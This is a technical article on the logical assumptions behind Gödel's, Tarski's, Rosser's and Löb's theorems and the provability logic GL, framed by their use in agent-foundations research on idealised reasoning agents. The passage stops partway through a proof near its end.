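# Which logical axioms the self-reference theorems used in agent foundations depend on

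## Provability, self-reference and the assumptions that can vary

Several theorems of mathematical logic concern what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, in their modern form, show that a consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements, and cannot prove its own consistency. Alfred Tarski's theorem shows that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 shows that a system that meets Gödel's conditions can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only if it proves φ. Payor's lemma, a more recent relative of Löb's theorem, rests on weaker assumptions.

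Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research that uses mathematics to study idealised reasoning agents. It uses self-reference theorems because a theorem prover is a simple model of a careful agent. Suppose an agent acts only after proving that the action is safe, and is deciding whether to build a successor that works the same way. There will be a proof that each of the successor's actions is safe. To approve the successor, however, the agent must infer "this is safe" from "there is a proof that this is safe", and Löb's theorem restricts that inference. The theorem can also help agents cooperate. When two programs read each other's source code and each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, Löb's theorem allows both searches to succeed, although the reasoning looks circular. Whether these results carry over to a less idealised agent depends on which properties of "provable"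 the theorem uses, because an agent that has limited time or holds its beliefs with probabilities may lack some of them.

### Formal theories and coded proofs

A formal theory has a language, a set of axioms and rules of inference. A mechanical procedure must be able to tell whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule, so it can also tell whether a finite list of formulas is a proof. The notation T ⊢ φ means that the theory T proves φ, i.e. that φ is a theorem of T.

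A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if all its theorems are true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can be unsound. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (Freund, 2023) shows that a theory containing basic arithmetic is consistent exactly when it proves no false statement of the form "every number has property P", where a computation can check P for any given number. If such a statement is false, it has a counterexample, which the theory can prove by calculation, so a theory that also proved the statement would be inconsistent. A consistent theory may still prove that a number with a certain property exists when there is none.

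The usual example of a theory is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has symbols for zero, successor, addition and multiplication. A handful of axioms govern these symbols and form a theory called Robinson arithmetic, or Q. PA adds induction for every formula of the language: if zero has a property, and the successor of any number with the property has it too, then all numbers have it. Without induction, Q can verify any particular sum, but Freund notes that it cannot prove x + y = y + x.

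PA is a theory of numbers, but it can express statements about proofs through Gödel's coding. The coding assigns every formula, and every finite list of formulas, a number from which a mechanical procedure can recover it. The code of φ is written ⌜φ⌝. Because proof-checking is mechanical, there is an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) that holds exactly when x codes a proof of the formula with code y. For any particular numbers x and y, PA proves Prf(x, y) if it is true and proves its negation if it is false. The provability predicate is the formula "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)". Logicians write □φ for this predicate applied to ⌜φ⌝ and read it as "φ is provable".

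PA can decide Prf for any given candidate proof, but it cannot always decide □φ. If φ has a proof, PA can prove □φ by checking that proof. If φ has no proof, proving ¬□φ would require ruling out infinitely many candidates, which PA cannot do in general.

Many different formulas identify the theorems. Kurahashi (2019), in *A note on derivability conditions*, calls a formula a provability predicate if PA proves its instance at ⌜φ⌝ exactly when φ is a theorem. Two such predicates hold of the same sentences but can differ in the general laws that PA proves about them. Rosser predicates, which count a proof only if no earlier proof refutes the same sentence, are the best-known deviant case. Other writers use the term more narrowly. Sevilla Molina's *Provability predicate*, an AI Alignment Forum entry, includes three of the laws discussed below in the definition. Kurahashi's wider usage is more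 convenient for asking what happens when a law fails.

### The fixed-point lemma

Let F(x) be any formula with one free variable. The fixed-point lemma, or diagonal lemma, supplies a sentence ψ such that

T ⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝).

Take "x is even" for F(x). The lemma then gives a sentence that the theory proves equivalent to the statement that this sentence's own code is even. Arithmetic has no word like "this", so the construction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* sets out in general form, works by substitution:

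1. For any number n that codes a formula with one free variable, let sub(n) be the code of the sentence that results from putting the numeral for n in place of that variable. A mechanical procedure computes sub, so arithmetic can express it.
2. Let B(x) be the formula "sub(x) is even", and let k be its code.
3. Let ψ be B(k), that is, the sentence "sub(k) is even".
4. By definition, sub(k) is the code of what results from putting k into the formula with code k. That formula is B(x), so the result is B(k), which is ψ. The theory can carry out this calculation. It therefore proves sub(k) = ⌜ψ⌝, and with it the equivalence of ψ and "⌜ψ⌝ is even".

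There is no paradox here, because the theory computes one number and the truth of ψ depends on the coding scheme. The lemma becomes powerful when F involves provability. If F(x) is "x is not provable", the lemma yields Gödel's sentence, ψ ↔ ¬□ψ. If F(x) is "if x is provable, then φ", it yields ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), the starting point of the usual proof of Löb's theorem.

The lemma guarantees only that ψ and F(⌜ψ⌝) provably have the same truth value, not that they mean the same thing. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns that the common description of such a ψ, that it "says of itself" that it has the property F, is suggestive at best.

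Freund proves the lemma in Q, without induction, and the proof uses no property of □. So a reasoner with an odd or weak notion of provability still has fixed points, as long as it can do elementary arithmetic about its own sentences.

### Four conditions on the box

The properties that vary are laws about □, four of which recur throughout the subject. In the table, ⊢ stands for proof in the agent's own theory, and □ stands for the agent's provability or belief.

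| Name | Statement | Plain reading for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nec (necessitation) | If ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ | If I prove it, I can prove that I prove it. |
| K (distribution) | ⊢ □(φ→ψ) → (□φ→□ψ) | I can prove that my theorems are closed under modus ponens. |
| 4 (introspection) | ⊢ □φ → □□φ | I can prove that, if φ is provable for me, so is its provability. |
| RM (monotonicity) | If ⊢ φ→ψ, then ⊢ □φ→□ψ | If I prove that φ implies ψ, I can prove that a proof of φ would bring a proof of ψ. |

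Nec applies only to theorems and does not justify the implication φ → □φ, so an agent that merely supposes φ may not conclude that φ is provable. Nec and 4 sound alike when put into words, but Nec describes what the agent does, while 4 is a statement that the agent itself can prove.

Ordinary provability in PA satisfies all four, for reasons Freund sketches. Nec holds because, if φ has a proof, □φ is a true existential statement whose witness a computation can check, and PA proves every true statement of that kind. K holds because a proof of φ→ψ and a proof of φ give a proof of ψ in one more step. Condition 4 follows from carrying out the argument for Nec inside PA. This step is laborious, and it is where problems tend to arise for unusual provability predicates and resource-limited reasoners. The numbering varies between papers. Kurahashi writes D2 for K and D3 for 4, while Freund reverses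 these labels.

RM follows from Nec and K in three steps:

1. Suppose ⊢ φ→ψ. By Nec, ⊢ □(φ→ψ).
2. By K, ⊢ □(φ→ψ) → (□φ→□ψ).
3. By modus ponens, ⊢ □φ→□ψ.

K does not follow from RM. K covers implications that the agent only believes, or that are provable for all it knows, whereas RM covers only implications that are already theorems. The two can be compared using a family of conditions that Kurahashi takes from lecture notes by Buchholz. The condition for n premises states that if the theory proves that n premises together imply ψ, it also proves "if each premise is provable, so is ψ". For zero premises this is Nec, and for one premise it is RM. For two premises it gives K, because φ→ψ and φ together imply ψ. Given Nec, the two-premise condition implies the conditions for every larger number. An agent that has RM without K can therefore draw out the consequences of each belief separately,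 but nothing guarantees that it can combine two beliefs. The missing ability is called C, or aggregation: □φ ∧ □ψ → □(φ∧ψ). Given Nec, K is equivalent to RM plus C.

### Normal and non-normal logics and their models

A modal logic leaves out the arithmetic and keeps only the box, the propositional connectives and the laws that govern them. It is normal if it contains all propositional tautologies and the axiom K, and is closed under modus ponens, Nec and the substitution of formulas for variables. The weakest normal logic is named K after this axiom. GL, the exact logic of ordinary provability in PA, adds one axiom to the logic K. A logic that lacks the axiom K or the rule Nec is non-normal. The most important example here is MN, which *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2022) defines by the tautologies, modus ponens, Nec and RM.

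One can show that a logic does not prove a formula by giving a model in which all the logic's theorems hold and the formula fails. For normal logics the standard tool is the Kripke model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes as a set of possible worlds, an accessibility relation between worlds, and an assignment of truth values to the basic sentences at each world. The sentence □φ is true at a world w when φ is true at every world accessible from w. If the box stands for belief, the accessible worlds are the situations that the agent at w has not ruled out. Introspection holds whenever the accessibility relation is transitive, but can fail otherwise. For example, suppose world a has access only to b, b has access only to c, and p is true only at b. Then □p is true at a and false at b, so □□p is false at a.

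No Kripke model of this kind can make K fail, because if φ→ψ and φ both hold at every accessible world, then so does ψ. K can fail in neighbourhood models, which are described in *Hypersequent calculi for non-normal modal and deontic logics* (2020). They replace the accessibility relation with a function that assigns to each world a set of sets of worlds, called its neighbourhoods. The sentence □φ is true at w when the set of worlds where φ holds is a neighbourhood of w. The neighbourhoods of w can be read as a list of the propositions that the agent believes at w. *Sequent calculi and interpolation for non-normal modal and deontic logics* (2019) gives the closure property of this list that corresponds to each law. Monotonicity holds if every superset of a neighbourhood is a neighbourhood, C holds if the intersection of any two neighbourhoods is a neighbourhood, and Nec holds if the set of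 all worlds is a neighbourhood.

A model with three worlds, 1, 2 and 3, separates RM from K. Let the neighbourhoods of every world be the sets with at least two members, so that the agent believes whatever holds in most worlds. Nec holds because the set of all worlds is a neighbourhood, and RM holds because every superset of a neighbourhood is a neighbourhood. Introspection holds because the agent has the same beliefs at every world. Let φ be true at 1 and 2 only, and ψ at 2 only. Then φ→ψ is true at 2 and 3. The agent believes φ and φ→ψ but not ψ, which holds at only one world, so K fails.

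### What it means for a result to depend on an axiom

The claim that result R depends on axiom A has two parts, which need different evidence. Deriving R from a set of axioms that includes A shows that the set is sufficient, but not that A is necessary, because another derivation might avoid A. Showing that A is necessary requires a model, or an actual provability predicate, that satisfies all the other assumptions while R fails. The three-world model shows in this way that K cannot be derived from Nec, RM and 4 alone.

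"All the other assumptions" has to include the fixed points. Consider a Kripke model with a single world that has access to itself. There □φ is true exactly when φ is, so Nec, K, 4 and every sentence □φ→φ hold, but Löb's theorem fails. This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem for arithmetic, because no sentence ψ in the model is equivalent to ¬□ψ. The fixed-point lemma guarantees such sentences for arithmetical predicates, but not for purely modal models. This is why results that turn modal countermodels into actual arithmetical predicates matter. Kogure and Kurahashi prove that some provability predicate obeys exactly the laws of MN, and that another obeys exactly those of MN with 4 added. So K can fail for actual provability predicates, as it does in the three-world model.

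The logic used in a derivation is also an assumption. Most derivations in this field use classical logic, which, among other things, lets a proof use the same assumption twice. Some results need only a weaker logic. For example, Gödel's theorems also apply to systems with intuitionistic logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

A set of conditions that passes both parts of the test is minimal only relative to the list of conditions considered, because a condition that cannot be dropped may still be replaced by something weaker. In the standard version of Gödel's second theorem, K and 4 (with Nec, which every provability predicate satisfies) ensure that a consistent theory cannot prove ¬□⊥, the sentence that no contradiction is provable. Neither K nor 4 can simply be dropped, since Kogure and Kurahashi report some predicates that satisfy K but not 4, and others that satisfy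 4 but not K, for which the theory does prove ¬□⊥. However, Kogure (2025), in *Provability interpretation of non-normal modal logics having neighborhood semantics*, cites a result of Kurahashi's that K can be replaced by C and a rule E, by which provably equivalent sentences have provably equivalent boxes. C, E and 4 together are strictly weaker than K and 4.

There may also be no single weakest set. Kurahashi gives four sets of conditions, none of which implies another. Each is enough to make unprovable the statement that no sentence is provable together with its negation, but none is enough to do the same for ¬□⊥. One set consists of Nec, RM and 4. Another consists of Nec and the condition that the theory proves φ→□φ for every existential φ of the checkable kind. This second set does not include RM, so whether the result depends on RM depends on what other conditions the reasoner satisfies.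 The two consistency statements are provably equivalent when K holds but need not be when it does not, so weakening the axioms can split what looked like one theorem into several.

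## What Gödel's first theorem and Tarski's theorem need

Gödel's first theorem and Tarski's theorem both follow from the fixed-point lemma in a few lines, and neither proof uses axiom K or axiom 4. The theorems therefore apply even to reasoners whose notion of provability is too weak for the standard proof of Löb's theorem.

### Gödel's undecided sentence

Let T be a consistent theory with enough arithmetic for the fixed-point lemma, and let G be the sentence the lemma gives for "x is not provable", so that T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. The first half of Gödel's theorem is that T does not prove G, and the second half is that T does not prove ¬G. Proving the first half takes four steps.

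1. Suppose T ⊢ G.
2. Then T ⊢ □G, by Nec.
3. Also T ⊢ ¬□G, by the fixed point.
4. So T proves a sentence and its negation, which contradicts consistency.

None of the three assumptions can be dropped. If □φ were the false formula 0 = 1 for every φ, Nec would fail, and T would prove ¬□G and therefore G. If T were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including G. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, cannot express enough about its own formulas to construct the fixed point. It is consistent, and it proves or disproves every sentence of its language.

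The second half needs one more assumption.

1. Suppose T ⊢ ¬G.
2. Then T ⊢ □G, by the fixed point and the classical rule that cancels a double negation.
3. Then T ⊢ G, if T proves □φ only when φ really is a theorem.
4. So T proves both G and ¬G, which contradicts consistency.

Step 3 uses the converse of Nec, which says that if T ⊢ □φ, then T ⊢ φ. This can fail even when T is consistent, because a consistent theory can prove false claims of provability. For example, let T be PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, then so is T, because by Gödel's second theorem PA cannot refute the new axiom. But T proves that PA proves every sentence, and hence that T does too. So T proves □G, and therefore ¬G, even though T does not prove G.

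Gödel excluded such theories by assuming ω-consistency. A theory is ω-consistent if it never proves that some number has a property while also proving, for each particular number, that this number lacks it. Suppose again that T ⊢ ¬G. Since T is consistent, G has no proof, so for each number n, T can show by calculation that n does not code a proof of G. By ω-consistency, T then cannot prove □G, which says that some number codes a proof of G. But T proves □G if it proves ¬G, so T cannot prove ¬G.

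Neither half of the proof uses K, which covers what follows from provable sentences, or 4, which covers the provability of provability. So the provability predicates of Kogure and Kurahashi that violate K still have undecided Gödel sentences. Freund likewise assumes conditions on provability only for Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem, and proves the first theorem and Tarski's theorem without them.

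If T is consistent, G is also true, because G has no proof in T and is equivalent to ¬□G. Popescu and Traytel (2021), in *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, show that this conclusion requires only a weak basic theory inside T to be sound, not T itself. The basic theory, such as Robinson arithmetic, is used for the calculations about proofs. So the unsound theory in the example above proves ¬G even though G is true.

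### Rosser's change to the sentence

In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency alone is enough for both halves if one uses a different sentence. Let the Rosser predicate □ᴿφ be the formula "some number codes a proof of φ, and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ". If T is consistent, no sentence has both a proof and a refutation, so □ᴿ holds of the same sentences as □. The fixed-point lemma gives a sentence R with T ⊢ R ↔ ¬□ᴿR.

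Rosser's change shows its value when T is supposed to disprove R:

1. Suppose T ⊢ ¬R, and let p be the code of a proof of ¬R.
2. By consistency, R has no proof. So T can show by calculation, for each number up to p, that it does not code a proof of R.
3. T can also prove that no number above p satisfies the definition of □ᴿR, since the smaller number p codes a proof of ¬R.
4. T proves that every number is either one of the finitely many numbers up to p or greater than p. So T ⊢ ¬□ᴿR.
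5. By the fixed point, T ⊢ R, which contradicts consistency.

In Gödel's argument T could refute each candidate proof separately but could not conclude that all of them fail, so ω-consistency had to fill the gap. Here the known proof p disposes of all the larger candidates at once, and only finitely many remain. The argument works for any sentence that T disproves: if T ⊢ ¬φ, then T ⊢ ¬□ᴿφ. (Taking ⊥ for φ, T even proves ¬□ᴿ⊥, a form of its own consistency.)

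The other half is harder for R than for G. Suppose T ⊢ R, with a proof coded by p. By consistency ¬R has no proof, so T can prove that no number below p codes one. Hence T ⊢ □ᴿR, while the fixed point gives T ⊢ ¬□ᴿR. For G, Nec gave the corresponding step, T ⊢ □G, directly. For R, T has to prove of each number below p that it doesn't code a proof of ¬R, and then combine these results into one statement about all numbers below p.

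Rosser's proof relies on two elementary facts about order that Gödel's does not need. For any particular n, the theory must prove that every number is less than, equal to or greater than n, and that the numbers up to n are exactly 0, 1, …, n. Oberhoff (2024), in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, derives both in Robinson arithmetic, without induction. Rosser's version is therefore a clear improvement for theories of arithmetic. For logics in general, Popescu and Traytel describe a tradeoff, since Rosser's version makes a weaker consistency assumption but needs extra assumptions about order and the coding of negation. A reasoner that can verify a proof it has found, but cannot reason about the order of proofs, may satisfy the assumptions for the unprovability of G without satisfying those for R.

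### Tarski's theorem

Tarski's theorem replaces provability with truth. Suppose that a formula True(x) is meant to pick out the true sentences of T's language. The natural requirement is that, for every sentence φ of the language,

T ⊢ True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ.

No consistent theory with the fixed-point lemma meets this requirement. The proof uses a formal version of the liar sentence, a sentence λ that the theory proves equivalent to the denial of its own truth.

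1. T ⊢ λ ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝), by the fixed point.
2. T ⊢ True(⌜λ⌝) → λ, by one direction of the biconditional. With step 1, True(⌜λ⌝) implies its own negation, so T ⊢ ¬True(⌜λ⌝).
3. T ⊢ λ, by steps 1 and 2.
4. T ⊢ λ → True(⌜λ⌝), by the other direction. So T ⊢ True(⌜λ⌝), which contradicts step 2.

The argument doesn't refer to proofs inside the theory, so it needs no condition on □. *Abstract Formulation of Tarski's Theorems*, a machine-checked version in the Archive of Formal Proofs, has Nec as a background assumption but never uses it.

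The theorem needs both directions of the biconditional. If True(x) is a formula that holds of nothing, such as x ≠ x, then True(⌜φ⌝) → φ is provable for every φ, and if it holds of everything, then φ → True(⌜φ⌝) is provable for every φ. Either direction alone is therefore consistent, but a useless truth predicate can satisfy it. Step 4 applies the second direction only to a sentence that T has already proved, so a rule like Nec could replace it, and Montague's theorem about reflection is based on this replacement. Step 2 also needs contraction, because it uses the assumption True(⌜λ⌝) twice, and some theories of truth avoid the contradiction by giving up contraction.

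This syntactic version of the theorem concerns what a theory can prove, and it applies to unsound theories too. It also applies to theories that add True as a new primitive symbol, provided the biconditionals cover sentences containing that symbol. If they cover only sentences without it, they don't cover the liar sentence, and the argument fails. A theory can therefore have a truth predicate for a smaller language than its own.

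The semantic version states that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the codes of the true arithmetical sentences. This does not follow from the unprovability of the biconditionals alone, because they might all be true even if the axioms do not prove them. The Archive of Formal Proofs obtains the semantic version by replacing "provable" with "true" in the syntactic proof. This works because the proof assumes only that the theorems of T are consistent and closed under the rules of logic, and the true sentences are too. Stronger axioms cannot avoid the semantic version, because its statement does not involve axioms.

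The semantic version also gives a proof of incompleteness. Arithmetic can define "provable in PA" but cannot define "true", so the two differ. If PA is sound, everything provable is true, so some true sentence has no proof. Its negation is false, so PA cannot prove that either. John Harrison checked an argument of this kind in the proof assistant HOL Light. Popescu and Traytel report that it covers any sound theory in the language of arithmetic whose axioms arithmetic can define, even if no mechanical procedure can recognise them. The argument needs neither Nec nor any other law about the box, but it assumes soundness, which is much stronger than consistency.

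### What machine-checked proofs have found

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof, so an author cannot leave an assumption implicit. Natarajan Shankar used one to check a proof of the first theorem in 1986. *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* (Paulson, 2014) describes what was apparently the first machine-checked proof of the second theorem. Both proofs were for particular theories. Popescu and Traytel instead used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove the theorems for an unspecified logic, adding assumptions only where a proof required them. The table gives their main results, including the Tarski proof in the Archive of Formal Proofs. All of these results also assume the fixed-point lemma.

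| Result | Assumptions about the theory and the predicate | Classical logic needed? |
|---|---|---|
| T does not prove G | Consistency, Nec | No |
| T does not prove ¬G, by Gödel's route | ω-consistency; T can verify or reject each candidate proof | No |
| T does not prove ¬G, by the shorter route | Consistency, Nec, converse of Nec | Only for sentences □φ |
| T proves neither R nor ¬R | Consistency; T can verify or reject each candidate proof; the coding of negation; two facts about order | No |
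| T does not prove every True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ | Consistency | No |
| T does not prove ¬□⊥ (second theorem) | Consistency, Nec, K, 4 | No |

"No" in the last column means that intuitionistic logic is enough, even though it does not generally allow ¬¬φ to be replaced by φ. On Gödel's own route, ¬G yields only ¬¬□G in intuitionistic logic, so the usual form of ω-consistency, which prevents T from proving □G, is not enough. Popescu and Traytel strengthen it so that T cannot prove ¬¬□G either. The shorter route does use double-negation elimination, but Popescu and Traytel (2026), in *An Abstract Formalization of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, note that the theory needs this rule only for sentences of the form □φ.

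Popescu and Traytel also identified a requirement that textbooks usually leave unstated. Under most codings, some numbers do not code a proof of anything. To show that no number codes a proof of G, the theory must rule out these numbers too, and it may be unable to do so even if it can check genuine proofs correctly. They call a formula for "x is a proof of y" clean if the theory can rule out the numbers that code no proof. Gödel's proof of the second half and both halves of Rosser's theorem need a clean formula, but the unprovability of G does not.

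The abstract account led to corrections of earlier work on the second theorem. Paulson's proof assumed that the theory was sound. Popescu and Traytel weakened this assumption to consistency by replacing about 5,000 lines of arguments about truth with derivations inside the formal system. They also found a gap in a 1973 argument by Robert Jeroslow meant to prove a form of the second theorem without K. Jeroslow exchanges two provably equivalent sentences inside the box, which his stated assumptions do not permit. One repair is to add the rule E, which permits the exchange and is much weaker than K, though it is still an assumption about the box.

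### Consequences for an agent

If an agent believes exactly the theorems of T, is consistent, can do elementary arithmetic and satisfies Nec, there is a true sentence G that it will never prove. If it can also reason about the order of its proofs, there is a sentence R that it can neither prove nor disprove. Adding G as an axiom does not make the agent complete, because the enlarged theory has a new provability predicate and a new Gödel sentence. Giving up K, 4 or classical logic does not make it complete either.

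Undecided sentences can concern matters that look practical, such as whether a program halts. Consider a program that searches for a proof of G and stops if it finds one. G is equivalent to the statement that this program runs forever. The program does run forever, but the agent cannot prove it. An agent that acts only on proofs therefore needs a policy for when it cannot settle a question about another program.

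Tarski's theorem limits how the agent can express trust in its own reasoning. The agent cannot define a truth predicate for its whole language, so it cannot use one to say "every sentence I can prove is true" in a single sentence. It can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of quantifier complexity, and so state the principle for those. To cover the whole language, it needs the reflection schema, which has a separate sentence □φ → φ for each φ.

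These two theorems alone do not prevent the agent from proving □φ → φ when φ is an ordinary statement, such as "this action of my successor is safe". Tarski's theorem rules out a predicate that satisfies both directions of the biconditional, and □φ → φ is only one direction. A consistent agent that satisfies Nec cannot prove □G → G, because it could then use the fixed point to derive ¬□G and then G, which such an agent cannot prove. But that derivation depends on the equivalence of G and ¬□G, and the statement about the successor is not obviously equivalent to its own unprovability. Extending the restriction to ordinary statements requires further assumptions about the box.

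## Löb's theorem, step by step

When a theory T satisfies K and 4 as well as Nec, the restriction on □φ → φ extends from Gödel's sentence to every sentence. Löb's theorem is the rule that if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. An agent can therefore prove "if I can prove that this action is safe, then it is safe" only if it can prove outright that the action is safe.

Löb found the theorem while answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that T ⊢ H ↔ □H. The answer is not obvious, because neither yes nor no leads to an immediate contradiction. T does prove H by Löb's theorem, because □H → H is one direction of the equivalence. According to Kurahashi, David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had already established Nec and K for provability predicates, and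 Löb added 4.

### The proof

Suppose T ⊢ □φ → φ. The proof begins by applying the fixed-point lemma to the formula "if x is provable, then φ", which gives a sentence ψ.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | Fixed point |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | Line 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | Nec |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | K |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | K |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | 4 |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | Lines 5 and 6 |
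| 8 | □φ → φ | Hypothesis |
| 9 | □ψ → φ | Lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | ψ | Lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □ψ | Nec |
| 12 | φ | Lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 3 and 4 amount to one use of RM, so only line 5 needs the full strength of K. Line 7 uses the assumption □ψ twice, which requires contraction.

The proof does not use the hypothesis until line 8, so □ψ → □φ holds for every φ. *Löb's Lemma*, a post that aims to make the theorem easier to prove from memory, treats this part as a separate lemma and adds the converse, □φ → □ψ. The converse follows by RM, since φ implies □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ.

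Since □ψ and □φ are equivalent, line 1 becomes

T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□φ → φ).

The self-referential sentence ψ is therefore equivalent to □φ → φ, the hypothesis of the theorem, which explains the last few lines. If T proves □φ → φ, it proves ψ, so by Nec it proves □ψ. It then proves □φ by line 7, and φ by the hypothesis.

### The internal form and the logic GL

Löb's theorem is a fact about T, and T can prove a version of it:

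□(□φ → φ) → □φ.

This internal form takes two more steps. By the equivalence above, T proves (□φ → φ) → ψ, so RM gives □(□φ → φ) → □ψ. Line 7 then turns □ψ into □φ. *A proof of inner Löb's theorem*, an AI Alignment Forum post, also derives the internal form from a self-referential sentence it calls the Löb sentence.

The internal form implies the ordinary theorem. If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) by Nec, so T ⊢ □φ by the internal form, and T ⊢ φ by the hypothesis.

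The logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, adds the internal form of Löb's theorem to the logic K as an axiom. GL doesn't need 4 as a further axiom, because 4 is already provable in it. The proof uses the formula B, defined as φ ∧ □φ.

1. B implies φ, so GL ⊢ □B → □φ, by RM.
2. Hence GL ⊢ φ → (□B → B), because φ and □φ together make up B.
3. GL ⊢ □φ → □(□B → B), by RM.
4. GL ⊢ □(□B → B) → □B, by the axiom of GL.
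5. GL ⊢ □φ → □B, by steps 3 and 4. Since B implies □φ, RM gives □B → □□φ, and so GL ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

For a predicate that satisfies Nec and K, then, 4 and the internal form are equivalent. Deriving the internal form from 4 depends on the fixed-point lemma, and a purely modal logic may have no fixed points. The logic K4, which adds 4 to K, does not prove the internal form. But any predicate that obeys the laws of K4 also obeys those of GL, so K4 is not the exact logic of any provability predicate, as Kogure and Kurahashi (2025) explain in *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements*.

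In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL contains every modal law of ordinary provability. A modal formula is a theorem of GL exactly when T proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's variables with arithmetical sentences and its boxes with the standard provability predicate. As Kurahashi states in *Rosser provability and normal modal logics* (2018), this requires that T prove no false existential statement whose instances can be checked mechanically. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" violates this condition, and it proves □⊥, which is not a theorem of GL.

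Solovay's proof starts from a formula that GL does not prove and a finite Kripke model in which the formula fails. It then constructs arithmetical sentences that imitate the worlds of the model and uses them to build an instance of the formula that T cannot prove. Saitou and Noguchi checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026), and they know of no earlier machine-checked proof.

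### Removing one assumption at a time

Showing that an assumption is necessary requires an operator that satisfies the other assumptions but violates the theorem. The simplest sentence to try is ⊥, for which the hypothesis □⊥ → ⊥ is axiom P, ¬□⊥. A consistent theory does not prove ⊥, so Löb's theorem fails for any consistent theory that proves ¬□⊥.

| Assumption removed | Operator for which the theorem fails | What still holds |
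|---|---|---|
| Fixed points | Truth at a single world that has access to itself | Nec, K, 4 |
| Nec | An operator that is false of every sentence | Fixed points, K, 4 |
| 4 | A Rosser predicate that satisfies K | Fixed points, Nec, K |
| K | A Rosser predicate that satisfies RM and 4 | Fixed points, Nec, RM, 4 |

**Fixed points.** In the single-world model introduced earlier, □φ has the same truth value as φ. The proof stops at line 1 when φ = ⊥, because that line requires a sentence with the same truth value as its own negation, and no such sentence exists.

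**Nec.** If □φ is the formula 0 = 1 for every φ, then K and 4 hold because their antecedents are false, and T proves □φ → φ for every φ. T also proves ψ, because ψ is equivalent to (0 = 1) → φ. Nec fails at lines 3 and 11, where T would have to prove 0 = 1. Without □ψ at line 11, φ does not follow. This operator is not a provability predicate, since those all satisfy Nec. It describes an agent that has no beliefs, and such an agent can consistently hold that all its beliefs are true.

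**Axiom 4.** T proves ¬□⊥ for every Rosser predicate, because T refutes ⊥. Claudio Bernardi and Franco Montagna, and later Toshiyasu Arai, constructed Rosser predicates that satisfy K. For such a predicate, taking φ = ⊥ makes ψ equivalent to ¬□ψ, so ψ is the predicate's Gödel sentence. Line 5 still gives □ψ → (□□ψ → □⊥). Since T proves ¬□⊥, it also proves □ψ → ¬□□ψ. If T proved □ψ → □□ψ as well, it would prove ¬□ψ and hence ψ, which a consistent theory satisfying Nec cannot do, so axiom 4 fails for ψ.

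Rosser predicates are unusual in making ¬□⊥ provable, but the internal form can also fail without 4 for a predicate that does not. Kurahashi's *The provability logic of all provability predicates* (2022) constructs a provability predicate whose modal laws are exactly those of the logic K, which proves neither ¬□⊥ nor the internal form.

However, 4 is not always a separate assumption. Nec and K concern individual sentences, but each has a stronger version for formulas with variables. Under the stronger version of Nec, if T proves that every number has a property, then T also proves that, for every number n, the statement that n has the property is provable. In *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, Kurahashi (2019) credits Wilfried Buchholz with the result that the stronger versions of Nec and K together imply 4, provided that the predicate has the usual existential form,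 "there is a proof". A Rosser predicate that satisfies K must therefore violate one of the stronger versions. In one of Kurahashi's examples, K holds even as a single statement about all formulas, so the stronger version of Nec fails. If an agent's provability predicate has the existential form and satisfies both stronger versions, the agent cannot escape Löb's theorem by giving up 4 alone.

**Axiom K.** Given Nec, K is equivalent to RM plus C (the principle that if two sentences are provable, so is their conjunction). Löb's theorem can fail if either RM or C is missing. Kurahashi constructed a Rosser predicate that satisfies RM and axiom 4 but not C. For φ = ⊥, line 4 follows from RM, and line 6 is an instance of axiom 4. T therefore proves that if ψ is provable, then so are □ψ and □ψ → ⊥. But without C, T cannot combine the two to get □⊥, so the proof fails at line 5.

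Andrzej Mostowski's predicate removes the other half. It counts every proof except a proof of ⊥, so T trivially proves ¬□⊥. Kogure and Kurahashi note that it satisfies C and 4. It violates RM because T proves ⊥ ∧ ⊥ → ⊥ but cannot prove □(⊥ ∧ ⊥) → □⊥.

A weaker replacement for RM preserves part of the theorem. Kurahashi (2025), in *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem*, combines C and 4 with the rule E, by which provably equivalent sentences have provably equivalent boxes. If T proves □(φ ∧ □χ) → φ for every sentence χ, then T proves φ. The proof uses the same ψ as before:

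1. ψ ∧ □ψ and φ ∧ □ψ are equivalent, by the fixed point. So □(ψ ∧ □ψ) and □(φ ∧ □ψ) are equivalent, by E.
2. T ⊢ □ψ → □(ψ ∧ □ψ), by 4 and C.
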